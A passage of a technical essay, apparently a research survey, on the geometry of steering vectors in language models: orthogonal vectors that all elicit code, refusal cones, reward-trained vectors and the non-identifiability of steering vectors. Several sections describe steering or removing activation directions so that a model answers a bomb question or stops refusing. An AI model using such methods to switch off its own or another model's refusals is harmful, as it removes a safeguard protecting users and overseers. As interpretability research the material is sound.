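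Mack and Turner had sometimes forced their vectors to be orthogonal so that they would produce different behaviours. Jacob G-W kept the constraint and looked for the same behaviour instead. Let v₀ be the starting vector, and let M(v) be the layer-16 residual stream on the bomb question, averaged over tokens, when v is added at layer 8. The loss for a new vector v is the distance

L(v) = ‖ M(v) − M(v₀) ‖

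which is zero if v leads to the same average activations as v₀. After each step of gradient descent, a projection removes whatever v has in common with the vectors already found:

v ← v − Σᵢ ( vᵢᵀv / ‖vᵢ‖² ) vᵢ

The sum includes v₀. Once v is trained it joins the list, and the search for the next vector begins.

The first several hundred vectors mostly produced Python, with some other languages. Vector 893 still produced something like JavaScript, but vector 894 produced a refusal followed by an offer of pseudocode. By about vector 1,032 most answers contained no code, and from about 1,300 most were ordinary refusals. After 1,558 vectors the search returned only vectors of length zero, so it found no vector in the remaining 490 dimensions that brought the model closer to the target than leaving it unsteered.

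As a numerical check, Jacob G-W computed the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities under each vector and under v₀ at the end of the bomb question. It stayed close to zero up to about vector 700 and then became erratic. This measures only the first token of the answer, and the sample answers differ more than the low divergence suggests. The model wrote a tidy class under v₀, but it left a bracket open under the first orthogonal vector and produced disconnected fragments of code under the second. "Write code" describes the vectors' shared effect only loosely, although the effect did carry over to other kinds of prompts.

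The new vectors also had to be much longer, with a norm of about 20 compared with 7 for v₀. When Jacob G-W scaled some of them down to a norm of 7, the model refused as it would without a vector.

The average of the first 20 vectors produced a plain refusal instead of code, and the average of the first two produced code, a refusal or both, depending on the run. A commenter pointed out that these averages are short. The average of n orthogonal vectors of norm a has norm a/√n, which is about 4.5 for 20 vectors of norm 20, and the individual vectors had already stopped working at norm 7. When Jacob G-W multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, they produced code. Rescaled averages worked less reliably for two other behaviours, answering like an alien species and posing science problems.

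### How much of one direction 800 vectors can share

Another commenter suggested that the model has a single true direction for code and that each vector the search found contains a small part of it. Let d be that direction, with length 1, and let u₁ to u_k be orthogonal vectors, also of length 1. The squared components of d along a full set of perpendicular axes add up to 1. The uᵢ can serve as k of those axes, so

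(dᵀu₁)² + … + (dᵀu_k)² ≤ 1

Each dᵀuᵢ is the cosine between d and uᵢ. If every cosine is at least α, then kα² ≤ 1, so there can be at most 1/α² such vectors. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved this bound in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* and showed that it can be reached as long as it does not exceed the number of dimensions.

| Cosine of each vector with d | Most orthogonal vectors possible | Component along d at norm 7 | Component along d at norm 20 |
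|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 2.1 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.035 | 816 | 0.25 | 0.7 |

The average cosine of 800 orthogonal vectors with d can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. With that cosine, a vector of norm 20 has a component of 0.7 along d, and a vector of norm 7 has a component of only 0.25. The starting vector, at norm 7, would also have a component of 0.7 if its cosine with d were 0.1. A single direction could therefore explain why there can be 800 orthogonal coding vectors, why they need a larger norm than the starting vector, and why they fail at norm 7.

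The number of vectors then depends mostly on how long they are allowed to be. If a vector needs a component c along d to produce code and can have a norm of up to N, there is room for (N/c)² such vectors. With c = 0.7, a norm of 20 allows about 800 and a norm of 28 would allow 1,600. The search did not penalise length, so the figure of 800 is weak evidence of how many ways the model represents code.

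Tramèr and colleagues deliberately built sets of orthogonal vectors that have the same effect on networks that classify handwritten digits. They computed the gradient of the loss for an image, then constructed orthogonal changes to the image that all had the same angle to that gradient. On average, 44 of these changes made one network misclassify the image, and for the most vulnerable images more than 200 did. All of them relied on the same gradient, so the number of orthogonal directions was not evidence of separate mechanisms.

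The bound depends on the vectors being almost exactly orthogonal. If their cosines with each other can be as high as ε, the maximum becomes

(1 − ε) / (α² − ε)

for ε below α². For α = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, that is 12 vectors instead of 11. Once ε reaches α², this limit disappears, so it need not apply to separate training runs whose vectors have low but positive cosines.

### Where the single direction fails

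The arithmetic allows a single direction, but the averages count against it. The component of an average along d is the average of the components:

dᵀ( (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ ) = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵀvᵢ

If each vector has a component of 0.7 along the same direction, so does their average. Averaging shrinks only the parts that point in other directions. The plain average of 20 vectors should therefore have produced code at least as well as each vector alone, but it produced a refusal.

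Random vectors would be another test. At a width of 2,048, the typical cosine between random vectors is 0.022, so a random vector of norm 20 would typically have a component of 0.44 along d, positive or negative. The component would exceed 0.7 for about 5% of these vectors, and if it were all that mattered, those vectors should make the model write code. That would be surprising, and it would take little compute to check.

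The origin of the starting vector is a problem as well. Gradient descent had trained v₀ to change layer 16 as much as possible for its length. If only the component along d mattered, a vector of length 0.7 along d would have had the same effect as v₀, and a vector of length 7 would have had ten times that effect. It would be odd for an optimiser to put 99% of the squared length of v₀ into directions that did nothing. (The method rewards any large change, though, and the change responsible for code may have been only part of it.)

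So the response to the vectors is probably not linear. Suppose the relevant change at layer 16 grows with the square of the vector's length, and orthogonal vectors do not interact. Shrinking a vector from length 20 to 7 would then leave 12% of its effect. In a plain average of n vectors, each vector has 1/n of its original length and contributes 1/n² of its original effect, so the total is 1/n of the full effect. Multiplying the average by √n would restore the full effect. This matches all the observations, including the mixed answers from the average of two vectors, which would have half the full effect. Other nonlinear responses, such as one with a threshold, could produce a similar pattern. A purely quadratic response would also make −v work as well as v, but nobody in the discussion reported trying −v.

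The failure of plain averages also suggests that the parts of the vectors perpendicular to d contribute to the effect. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of such parts. It defines an axis for each prompt as the line between the current activation and one that would give fluent text with the concept. A steering vector then has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. Several overlapping concepts contribute to the perpendicular part, which helps the steering if the target concept outweighs the others there and otherwise delays or blocks the effect. One vector can therefore succeed on a prompt where another, equally aligned with the axis, fails.

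Gao and colleagues report the expected pattern in experiments with 100 concepts. They also argue that one can estimate the size of the perpendicular part in advance but not predict whether it will help, which makes it hard to use the theory to predict what will happen on a particular prompt. If the theory is right, the code search had an advantage over random vectors, because at a cosine of 0.035, 99.9% of a vector's squared length is perpendicular to d, and gradient descent could choose that part so that it helped.

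### Redundant features, adversarial directions and code tokens

Jacob G-W proposed that the model might represent common concepts redundantly. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with each other. If code has to appear together with many other features, the model could benefit from having several directions for code and using whichever one interferes least. Common concepts should then have more orthogonal vectors than rare ones. The KL divergences were at first consistent with this, since they stayed low for many coding vectors but only a few alien or science-problem vectors.

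After reading more of the outputs, however, Jacob G-W found that the alien and science-problem behaviours also had about 800 vectors each. This largely removes the evidence for redundancy. Three sets of 800 orthogonal vectors cannot fit into 2,048 dimensions without overlapping, so the coding vectors cannot all be directions the model reserves for code. Besides, a few spare directions would be enough to avoid interference, whereas 800 would take up 39% of the residual stream.

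The vectors might instead be adversarial, exploiting how the later layers compute without resembling anything those layers normally receive. Their length suggests this. Jacob G-W argued against this explanation because the vectors work on different prompts and because the KL divergences looked so different for different behaviours. The later reading of the outputs removed most of the second argument. The first is also weak, because an activation far outside the normal range can still have the same effect on every prompt. As a test, Jacob G-W suggested letting the unsteered model write code many times and checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its residual stream. Without that test, the adversarial explanation remains a serious possibility.

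A commenter suggested instead that each vector stands for one token associated with code, such as "class" or "def", which the model then plans to use soon. That would explain why there are hundreds of vectors and why plain averages fail, since the average of several tokens is not a token. But the rescaled averages do produce code. The loss also trained every vector toward the same layer-16 activations, and the first 700 or so vectors gave nearly the same probabilities for the first token of the answer. Vectors for different tokens would probably give different probabilities.

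### Convergence by layer 16

The least surprising explanation is that layers 9 to 16 turn many different inputs into nearly the same output. One reader tested this with a harmless question about feeding a cat. The layer-16 activations under different coding vectors were similar to each other (high cosine similarity), except for those under the last vectors in the list, which also produced less code. The similarities were low with random vectors.

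Training rewarded this convergence on the bomb question, so it is expected there, but the cat question was not used in training. Vectors that were not trained to agree give better evidence. In the comments on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a reader asked about two orthogonal vectors that happened to affect a larger Qwen model in the same way. The changes they caused at the later layer had a cosine similarity of 0.52 across all tokens and 0.87 at the marker just before the model's answer. The average across all pairs of vectors from that run was 0.25, so even vectors with different effects converged somewhat.

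If the layers between 8 and 16 were linear, the convergence explanation would be the same as the single-direction explanation. Let J be the matrix that maps layer 8 to layer 16, and let t be the wanted change at layer 16. If Jv = t, then J(v + n) = t for every n in the null space of J. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a formal result on this kind of freedom in choosing v. The shortest solution v* is perpendicular to the null space, so every other solution has the same component along v*, which makes v* the "true direction". Any average of solutions would also be a solution, but again the experiment did not find this.

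Convergence in the real model must therefore involve nonlinear layers. Many directions with little effect of their own would still help, because a search could use them to make a new vector orthogonal to the old ones without disturbing its effect. Another commenter had seen signs of such directions in GPT-2, where random vectors drawn evenly from all directions changed the output much less than random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations.

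The coding experiment suggests that gradient descent at layer 8 can find hundreds of vectors that produce the same state at layer 16, if they are allowed to be about three times as long as v₀. The model could still have a well-defined representation of code at layer 16, but a single vector trained at layer 8 is not enough to identify it.

### Cones of directions for refusal

For refusal, many directions work at a more ordinary length. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) trained refusal directions by gradient descent in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Adding more of a direction had to make refusals steadily more likely, and removing it from the activations had to make them less likely without changing answers to harmless prompts. The paper scaled each direction it added to the length of the contrastive direction, which is the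 average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The coding vectors have no comparable reference length, but they failed at the length of v₀.

The researchers then looked for a whole region of directions. With N orthogonal vectors b₁ to b_N, each of length 1, a cone consists of all the combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λᵢ is negative and at least one is positive. At each training step they drew random directions from the cone, computed the loss for those and for the bᵢ, updated the bᵢ, and made them orthogonal again. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions. In the Qwen family, larger models supported higher-dimensional cones, perhaps because their residual streams are wider.

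The evaluation covered 256 directions sampled from each cone. All of them had the same length, so this is the test that the coding vectors passed only when their averages were rescaled. It is also stricter, since gradient descent had to make the mixtures work as well as the individual vectors.

However, a cone does not necessarily mean that refusal has several dimensions. Suppose that only one direction d matters, and it runs through the centre of the cone. Its cosine with each bᵢ is then 1/√N, or 0.45 for five dimensions. For any other direction in the cone, scaled to length 1, the cosine with d is (λ₁ + … + λ_N)/√N. Non-negative numbers whose squares add up to 1 have a sum of at least 1, so this cosine is also at least 1/√N. Adding any direction from the cone would then push the model along d, with the weakest effect at the edges. Consistent with this, Wollschläger and colleagues found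 that the edges tend to degrade first, and that the worst directions get worse as the number of dimensions rises.

A single direction is a weaker explanation for the effects of removing a direction. If an activation lies along d, removing its component along one of the bᵢ leaves 1 − 1/N of its component along d, or 80% in five dimensions. That should have only a mild effect, yet removing directions from throughout the cones had a strong one. In the smallest Gemma model, different directions from a four-dimensional cone also seemed to work on partly different prompts. The mechanism is probably more complicated than one linear readout.

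The removal test is also stronger evidence that these directions are the model's own. Removing a direction that ordinary activations do not contain would change nothing, so these refusal directions must be present to some extent for their removal to matter. A coding vector at norm 20, by contrast, could pass every test in the search without ever appearing in the unsteered model.

### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

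Two orthogonal directions can still be parts of the same mechanism. If r and v are orthogonal and v has length 1, removing v from an activation x does not change its component along r:

rᵀ( x − v vᵀx ) = rᵀx

But this holds only at the point where v is removed. The next layer computes from the altered activation and may add less along r than it otherwise would. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the contrastive one and found that removing either direction weakened the other in the later layers.

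They therefore defined a stricter condition. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every one of those layers,

cos( x, λ ) = cos( x without μ, λ ) and cos( x, μ ) = cos( x without λ, μ )

Here "x without μ" is the activation the model reaches when μ is removed at this layer and all earlier ones. This condition means that removing one direction leaves the other exactly as strong as before, even after all the intervening nonlinear steps. To find such directions, the researchers added a penalty on the squared changes in these cosines, measured at the last token of the prompt.

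Several directions that were nearly independent of the contrastive direction and of each other still affected refusal much more than random vectors did. Each further direction had a weaker effect. In the smallest Gemma model, the effects of several independent directions added up, but combining contrastive directions from different layers brought no gain. Optimised text in the prompt could also shift the activations along one of the independent directions, although ordinary prompts may rarely do this.

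More than one property of the activations therefore seems to influence whether a model refuses. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that refusal has several distinct mechanisms. Their definition of independence doesn't quite establish this, because it compares how strongly two directions appear in the activations, not whether their effects later converge. Two independent directions could still act through the same mechanism, as two switches can control one lamp. They also acknowledge that they trained all the directions toward the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

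### Reward-trained vectors that could not be replaced

Some learned vectors do not have equally good orthogonal alternatives. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained single vectors for mathematical reasoning, using only a reward for correct answers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one vector at layer 14 or 15 raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 24.8% to 43.3% or 43.9%, close to the 46.0% from full fine-tuning. All these scores are for answers generated without random sampling.

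Sinii and colleagues had noticed that vectors trained at different layers seemed unrelated, and they knew from the coding experiment that orthogonal vectors can produce the same behaviour. To test whether that was happening here, they trained two more vectors at each of these two layers, keeping all three vectors at a layer orthogonal to one another. Neither new vector matched the original's accuracy, and accuracy fell with each additional vector.

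The bound on squared cosines suggests a reason. Suppose again that one direction d matters most. If the original vector has a cosine of 0.9 with d, a vector orthogonal to it can have a cosine of at most √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. If the second vector reaches that value, a third vector orthogonal to both must have a cosine of 0. If the original's cosine were only 0.1, the next two vectors could both have cosines at least as large. A decline from the very first replacement therefore suggests that the original reward-trained vector already contained a large share of whatever works best at that layer.

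The comparison with the coding vectors is not entirely fair, though. The coding search had one target on one prompt and no limit on the vectors' length. Reward training gives much less information per example, so the additional constraint may have made a good vector harder to find even if one exists. The measures also differ, because even a small loss of quality lowers accuracy on maths problems, whereas badly broken Python still counts as code. If Jacob G-W had scored the vectors by whether the code runs, the decline might also have begun with the first replacement.

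Whether a steering vector has hundreds of equivalents depends on the layer, the vector's allowed length and how demanding the behaviour is. The lack of good replacements in the reasoning experiment shows that the trained vector is unusually effective, but it doesn't show that the vector encodes a concept.

### Many vectors for one concept, or one concept with many dimensions

Some concepts need more than one direction. To represent where a city is, a model needs at least two numbers, such as latitude and longitude. A vector that pushes the location north and an orthogonal one that pushes it east both change the model's answer about where the city is, but to different places. If a researcher only recorded whether the answer had changed, the two vectors would look like interchangeable ways of producing the same behaviour. Counting the vectors that work is therefore not enough to tell whether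 a concept has several dimensions. The researcher also needs to check whether the vectors differ in a way that makes sense.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal and non-compliance. Steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals, as if they all adjusted a single control. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers also found a shared core of refusal features, along with others specific to a style or subject. This suggests that one dimension controls whether the model refuses and several control how, so a yes-or-no measure of refusal would detect only the first.

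The evidence on truth is less complete. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) also used the cone method to find cones of directions that change how models judge true and false statements, in models of several sizes and architectures. But nobody has yet found meaningful labels for the vectors that span these cones. They might correspond to facts about time, geography or everyday life, or they might be an arbitrary set of axes around a single direction. One could test this by checking whether each vector affects some kinds of statements more than others, and whether a new training run produces the same divisions.

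Mack and Turner proposed that if a vector has an unusually large effect for its length, the later layers probably use its direction. By that standard, the later layers are more likely to use the direction of the starting vector for code than those of its replacements, which had to be almost three times as long. The evidence for the refusal cones is also stronger than for those replacements, since the cones' directions work at the size of a natural difference and removing them changes what the model does.

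The existence of many vectors that produce the same behaviour is strongest as evidence against the concept reading when the vectors are unusually long, have no identifiable differences in meaning, and are absent from the unsteered model's activations when the behaviour occurs. The coding vectors are unusually long and appear not to differ in meaning, but whether they are absent from the unsteered model's activations has not been tested. Calling any one of them the model's direction for code would be a mistake. Even if they all contained an equal share of such a direction, that share would account for only about 1/800 of each vector's squared length.

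## Whether a model's outputs can single out one vector

The coding and refusal experiments each found several vectors that produce the same behavior. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, which Sohan Venkatesh and Ashish Mahendran Kurapath first posted in February 2026, argues that this is unavoidable. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if different values of it would lead to different observations. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that steering vectors are not identifiable, because for any vector, infinitely many others pointing in different directions have the same effect on the output. If so, successful steering can't by itself show that a vector represents a concept. That conclusion is reasonable, but the paper's evidence for it is weak, and the argument applies better to averaged vectors than to learned ones.

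### The null-space argument

The first premise is the linear approximation used earlier, that adding αv to the residual stream changes the next-token scores by about αJv. Here J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of the scores' derivatives with respect to the stream. The second premise is that the rank of J is smaller than the width d of the stream. J then has a null space of d − rank(J) dimensions. Adding any vector v₀ from this null space to v doesn't change Jv, so the approximate effect on the scores stays the same.

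Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates and the third has no effect on the output. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) then steer identically, although their cosine similarity is 1/√26, or about 0.20. Replacing the 5 with 50 lowers it to about 0.02.

The algebra is correct, but Venkatesh and Kurapath define equivalent vectors by outputs alone, even though they state their result for a researcher who can also observe the activations at the steered layer. Such a researcher could check whether the third coordinate normally changes with the concept, which would distinguish (1, 0, 0) from (1, 0, 5). Researchers also don't infer contrastive directions from outputs. They compute them with the averaging formula, which gives a single answer, so the argument only undermines treating successful steering as confirmation of that answer.

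### Random additions to a steering vector

To test the prediction, Venkatesh and Kurapath built a contrastive vector v for each of three traits (formality, politeness and humour) from 50 prompt pairs per trait, at a middle layer of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They drew random directions u perpendicular to each v, generated text for 100 new prompts with v and with v + u, and scored it mainly by counting words typical of the trait. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two mean scores divided by the standard deviation. With ten random directions per trait, d averaged 0.08 for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama. Values below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible.

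How surprising this is depends on the length of u. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe choosing it so that v + u is about as long as v. Because the two are perpendicular,

‖v + u‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖u‖²

so if the sum is at most 5% longer than v, u is at most 32% as long as v, and the cosine between v and the sum is at least 0.95. Two vectors that similar should have similar effects whether or not J has a null space. Elsewhere the paper gives u a length of 1, but its text does not state the length of v. If v were as long as the natural changes that Shih and colleagues measured, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would give a cosine of 0.94 in their Qwen model and 0.62 in their Llama model, so the same test could be trivial in one model and demanding in another.

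Another result is harder to reconcile with the theory. When Venkatesh and Kurapath steered with u alone, the scores were 95.6% to 101.5% of those for v. If u were in the null space, steering with it alone would be the same as not steering. So either v did not raise the scores above those of the unsteered model, or random directions make text as formal, polite or funny as vectors built to do so. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the values above 100% to scores near the top of the scale, but if scores are at the maximum, we can't use them to tell steering from no steering either. The unsteered trait scores would settle the matter, but the text does not give them. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but their figures are equally compatible with v, u and v + u all having no measurable effect on the traits.

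The April 2026 version covers five traits, including truthfulness and agreeableness, and tests each vector on familiar prompts, new topics and new genres. Most differences between v and v + u were small, but Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the familiar prompts. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average text steered with one vector would then score higher than 76% of the texts steered with the other, which is too large a difference to call the vectors equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these values to higher variance in the classifiers. But Cohen's d divides the difference in means by the standard deviation, so a noisier classifier should make it smaller.

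They also measured the next-token scores directly, with u as long as v. Adding u moved the scores between 54% and 105% as far as v did, whereas a null-space vector would not have moved them at all. As evidence that v and v + u are equivalent, the paper gives the distance between the scores under v and v + u, divided by the distance between the scores under v and a random vector w of the same length. This ratio was about 0.71 for Qwen, but it would be the same in a network where every direction matters equally. If J has no null space and stretches every direction by the same factor s, the first distance is s‖u‖ and the second is s‖v − w‖. Since v and w are nearly perpendicular, v − w is about √2 times as long as u, and the ratio is about 1/√2, or 0.71.

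### Two vectors with a cosine of −0.54

In another experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared vectors computed as mean differences with vectors computed as principal components. One pair received similar scores even though the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54.

The null-space argument allows this, within limits. Scale both vectors to length 1, and write each as a shared effective part r plus its own null-space part:

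v = r + n₁ and p = r + n₂

Suppose two unit vectors have the same effect because they share a component r and differ only in their null-space parts, n₁ and n₂. Their cosine is ‖r‖² + n₁ᵀn₂. Each null-space part has a squared length of 1 − ‖r‖², so the cosine can't be lower than 2‖r‖² − 1. For a cosine of −0.54, ‖r‖² can be at most 0.23, so at least 77% of each vector's squared length would have no effect. This would have to be true even of the mean difference, which is the standard way to build a steering vector.

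A simpler explanation is that the scores did not depend on the direction. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so an algorithm may return either p or −p. If nobody corrects the sign, adding the component could easily push the model away from the trait. A score that stays the same even then probably isn't measuring the effect of steering. Scoring text generated with −v would be a good check, because subtracting a working formality vector should make text less formal.

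### Low rank without a null space

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions matter, and 116 to 139 of Qwen's 2,048. They collected activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions in which the activations vary noticeably, rather than computing the figures from J. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, the directions in which activations vary can be quite different from the directions that matter, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not verified the connection. Their method would also have found a large "null space" in any model. If each prompt contributes one activation, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would look inert.

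Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, did compute exact Jacobians, for 1,000 Wikipedia passages in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. They multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to get the effect of a small change on the final residual stream. For a change at Llama's first layer, the product had an effective rank of 6.7, and for a change at the last layer about 436. The effective rank is

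exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ), with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

where the singular values σᵢ are the factors by which the matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions.

This confirms that a few directions dominate, but a low effective rank doesn't imply a null space. A matrix with one singular value of 1 and 4,095 singular values of 0.005 has an effective rank of about 3, yet every direction has an effect. A vector along a weak direction must be 200 times as long to have as large an effect as one along the strong direction. Fernando and Guitchounts also report each layer's condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. In Llama it is typically 100 to 1,000 in the middle layers and up to about a million elsewhere. Since these numbers are finite, the smallest singular values are above zero, so no layer eliminates a direction completely, and neither does a product of such matrices.

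After the last layer, the model rescales the final state to a standard length before computing token scores, so a change that only lengthens the final state has no effect. The direction of the final state is therefore an exact null direction. This is enough for the second premise to hold, but it gives just one direction per prompt, and that direction changes from prompt to prompt.

For two steering vectors to be equivalent in general, their difference has to be in the null space for every prompt and every token the model generates, since each new token changes the activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise this and point out that more prompts don't help if all the null spaces coincide, but they only assume that the null spaces coincide. If the null spaces were unrelated and J had a rank of 59, each new prompt would remove 59 dimensions from the part they share, and nothing would be left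 after 70 prompts. Real null spaces are surely related to some extent, so the number of prompts needed is somewhere between these extremes.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared Jacobians from the middle of four language models on encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics and news. They found that the Jacobians varied considerably and that the average did not resemble the individual ones. They define a direction's context coherence as the length of its average effect divided by the average length of its effects. It is 1 if the direction has the same effect in every context and 0 if the effects cancel. For example, a direction that raises a trait score by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has a coherence of 0. Adding it to a steering vector would change every answer but not the average trait score. An experiment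 that compares averages, as most experiments on formality and politeness do, could mistake such a direction for one in the null space.

The objections so far rule out exact equivalence on all prompts, but approximate equivalence may be enough in practice. If J stretches a direction by a factor of σ, adding a vector of length β along it changes the output by βσ. This change stays below a tolerance ε as long as β is less than ε/σ, so β can be large when σ is small. There are therefore probably many vectors that have low cosine similarity to each other but nearly the same effect, although each weak direction has a limit beyond which the outputs differ by more than ε.

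Even if J has an exact null space, a researcher can use the outputs to single out one vector by choosing the shortest of the equivalent vectors. This vector, v*, is the only one of them without a null-space component. In the three-coordinate case, it is (1, 0, 0).

However, the vector that rule picks depends on the coordinates. Suppose a second network stores h₃ + h₁ where the first stores h₃, and its later layers are adjusted so that it computes the same function. The vector (1, 0, 0) becomes (1, 0, 1), but the shortest equivalent vector in the new network is (1, 0, 0), which corresponds to (1, 0, −1) in the old one. The shortest vector is still well defined for any given frozen model.

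### Why gradient descent from zero avoids the null space

Venkatesh and Kurapath computed their vectors from activations and did not train any. Their argument does not carry over directly to learned vectors, for a reason that takes only a few lines to derive. In the linear case, the loss depends on v only through Jv, so it has the form L(v) = ℓ(Jv). Its gradient is

∇L = Jᵀg

where g is the gradient of ℓ. For any null-space vector n,

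nᵀ∇L = nᵀJᵀg = (Jn)ᵀg = 0

so the gradient is always perpendicular to the null space. If v starts at zero and every step follows the gradient, v never acquires a null-space component. In the three-coordinate case, training can arrive at (1, 0, 0) but never at (1, 0, 5). With several prompts the gradient is a sum of such terms, and it is perpendicular to the null space that the prompts share.

Mathematicians know this well from linear regression with more unknowns than equations. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) shows that weights that start with no null-space component never gain one during gradient descent, and that the shortest exact solution is the only one without such a component. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) proves that gradient descent converges to this shortest solution if the step size is small enough. A vector trained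 in this way would be v*.

Real training runs learn different vectors, as the five runs on a Python function did. In the linear case with one best v*, the null space can't fully explain the differences, because something has to give the learned vectors their null-space components. There are three possible sources of these components.

The most obvious source of disagreement between runs is a random start, since gradient descent never removes the starting vector's null-space component. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, this leftover component can be no longer than the starting vector, which had length 1. By the earlier formula for runs with a shared direction and perpendicular leftovers, a cosine as low as 0.2 would then require v* to be no longer than 0.5, half the length of the random start. If the finished vectors were much longer than 1, the start can't account for the disagreement in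 this simple way. An easy test would be to subtract each run's starting vector from its finished vector before comparing runs.

The starting point may also matter less for language models than for regression. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that if a linear classifier can fit its data perfectly and the loss is of the exponential type, the final direction doesn't depend on where training starts. The usual classification losses are of this type, and the language-modelling loss is closely related to them. But the result describes the limit of very long training, and a steering vector trained for 20 steps is unlikely to be near that limit.

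Another candidate is the optimiser. Most researchers train with Adam or a variant, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. If the output is h₁ + 0.1h₂, the gradient is proportional to (1, 0.1), but Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). About 40% of that step's squared length lies in the null space, even though v started at zero. But Adam would take the same steps in a second run with the same start and data order, so it can only magnify differences that have another source, such as a change in data order.

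The last candidate is nonlinearity. As v grows, the activations and J change, so a component that was useful early in training may have no effect later, and two runs that start close together may move toward different solutions. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) proves that a linearised network reaches the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point. It does not show whether the same is true of the full network, where the gradient's direction is not constant.

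To the extent that the linear picture holds, a vector trained from zero by plain gradient descent has no irrelevant components. A cosine near zero between such a vector and a contrastive direction therefore suggests that the contrastive direction has some.

### Constraints that pick out one vector

A norm penalty is the simplest way to make training reproducible. Adding λ‖v‖² to the loss shrinks every component of v at each step, and training rebuilds only those that reduce the original loss. In the linear case with a convex loss, the minimum is unique and has no null-space component for any positive λ, and it approaches v* as λ becomes small. The resulting direction gives the most effect for the vector's length, but the model's activations may not vary along it when the concept is present.

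Preferring sparse vectors can lead to a different choice than preferring short ones. Suppose the output is 2h₁ + h₂ and the target is 2. The shortest solution is (0.8, 0.4), while the solution with the smallest sum of absolute entries, a measure that favors sparsity, is (1, 0). Each criterion has a unique solution, but both solutions give the same output, so the output is no reason to prefer either. Which kind of solution training finds can depend on how a researcher parameterizes the vector. *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019) shows that ordinary gradient descent from zero finds the shortest solution. If each coefficient is instead a product of two trained numbers that start near zero, gradient descent finds a sparse solution under suitable conditions.

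The sparse solution is the right one only if the model's own direction is sparse. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest sparsity as a remedy, citing a theorem from signal processing. The theorem requires the Jacobian J to roughly preserve the length of every vector with few non-zero entries, and they warn that Jacobians usually won't meet this condition unless the prompts are chosen carefully. It is also doubtful that the direction is sparse in the entries of the residual stream, because the style vectors that Popp and colleagues learned were spread over about 1,600 of 2,560 entries.

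*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) makes a more sensible assumption, that texts differ in only a few concepts at a time. A contrastive direction ideally comes from pairs of texts that differ in one concept only, but Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues note in the workshop version, *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, that such pairs are hard to obtain. Their method instead trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences in activations between texts that differ in several unknown concepts. Under its assumptions, the method recovers one steering vector per concept, up to the order and lengths of the vectors.

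A weaker guarantee, known as linear identifiability, only ensures that the method recovers some invertible mixture of the concept directions. If a₁ is the direction for formality and a₂ the direction for politeness, the method might recover a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. These two vectors contain all the information about both concepts, but adding either of them changes both formality and politeness. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* points out that undoing the mixture requires, for every concept, pairs that differ only in that concept, which is the data the method was meant to avoid.

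Another source of information is data from several environments, meaning collections of text in which the concepts occur in different combinations. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* proves that a sufficiently diverse set of environments can identify a collection of concepts, and applies the approach to steering language models toward truthful answers. Venkatesh and Kurapath also list several environments among the conditions that would identify a steering vector up to order and scale. But their proof recovers the concepts only up to an invertible transformation, which can mix them so that each vector changes several concepts. They concede that uniqueness needs further assumptions.

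Statistical independence would give the stronger guarantee. If activations are a linear mixture of independent concepts, at most one of which is normally distributed, independent component analysis recovers each concept's direction up to order and scale. But formal writing tends to be polite, so independence is a poor assumption for formality and politeness, two of the three traits in the paper's first experiments.

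The remaining suggestion in the paper is to keep only vectors that are consistent across layers, on the grounds that a null-space component at one layer would generally become visible at the next. The chain rule rules this out. If D is the Jacobian of the layer in between, then

J_ℓ = J_{ℓ+1} D

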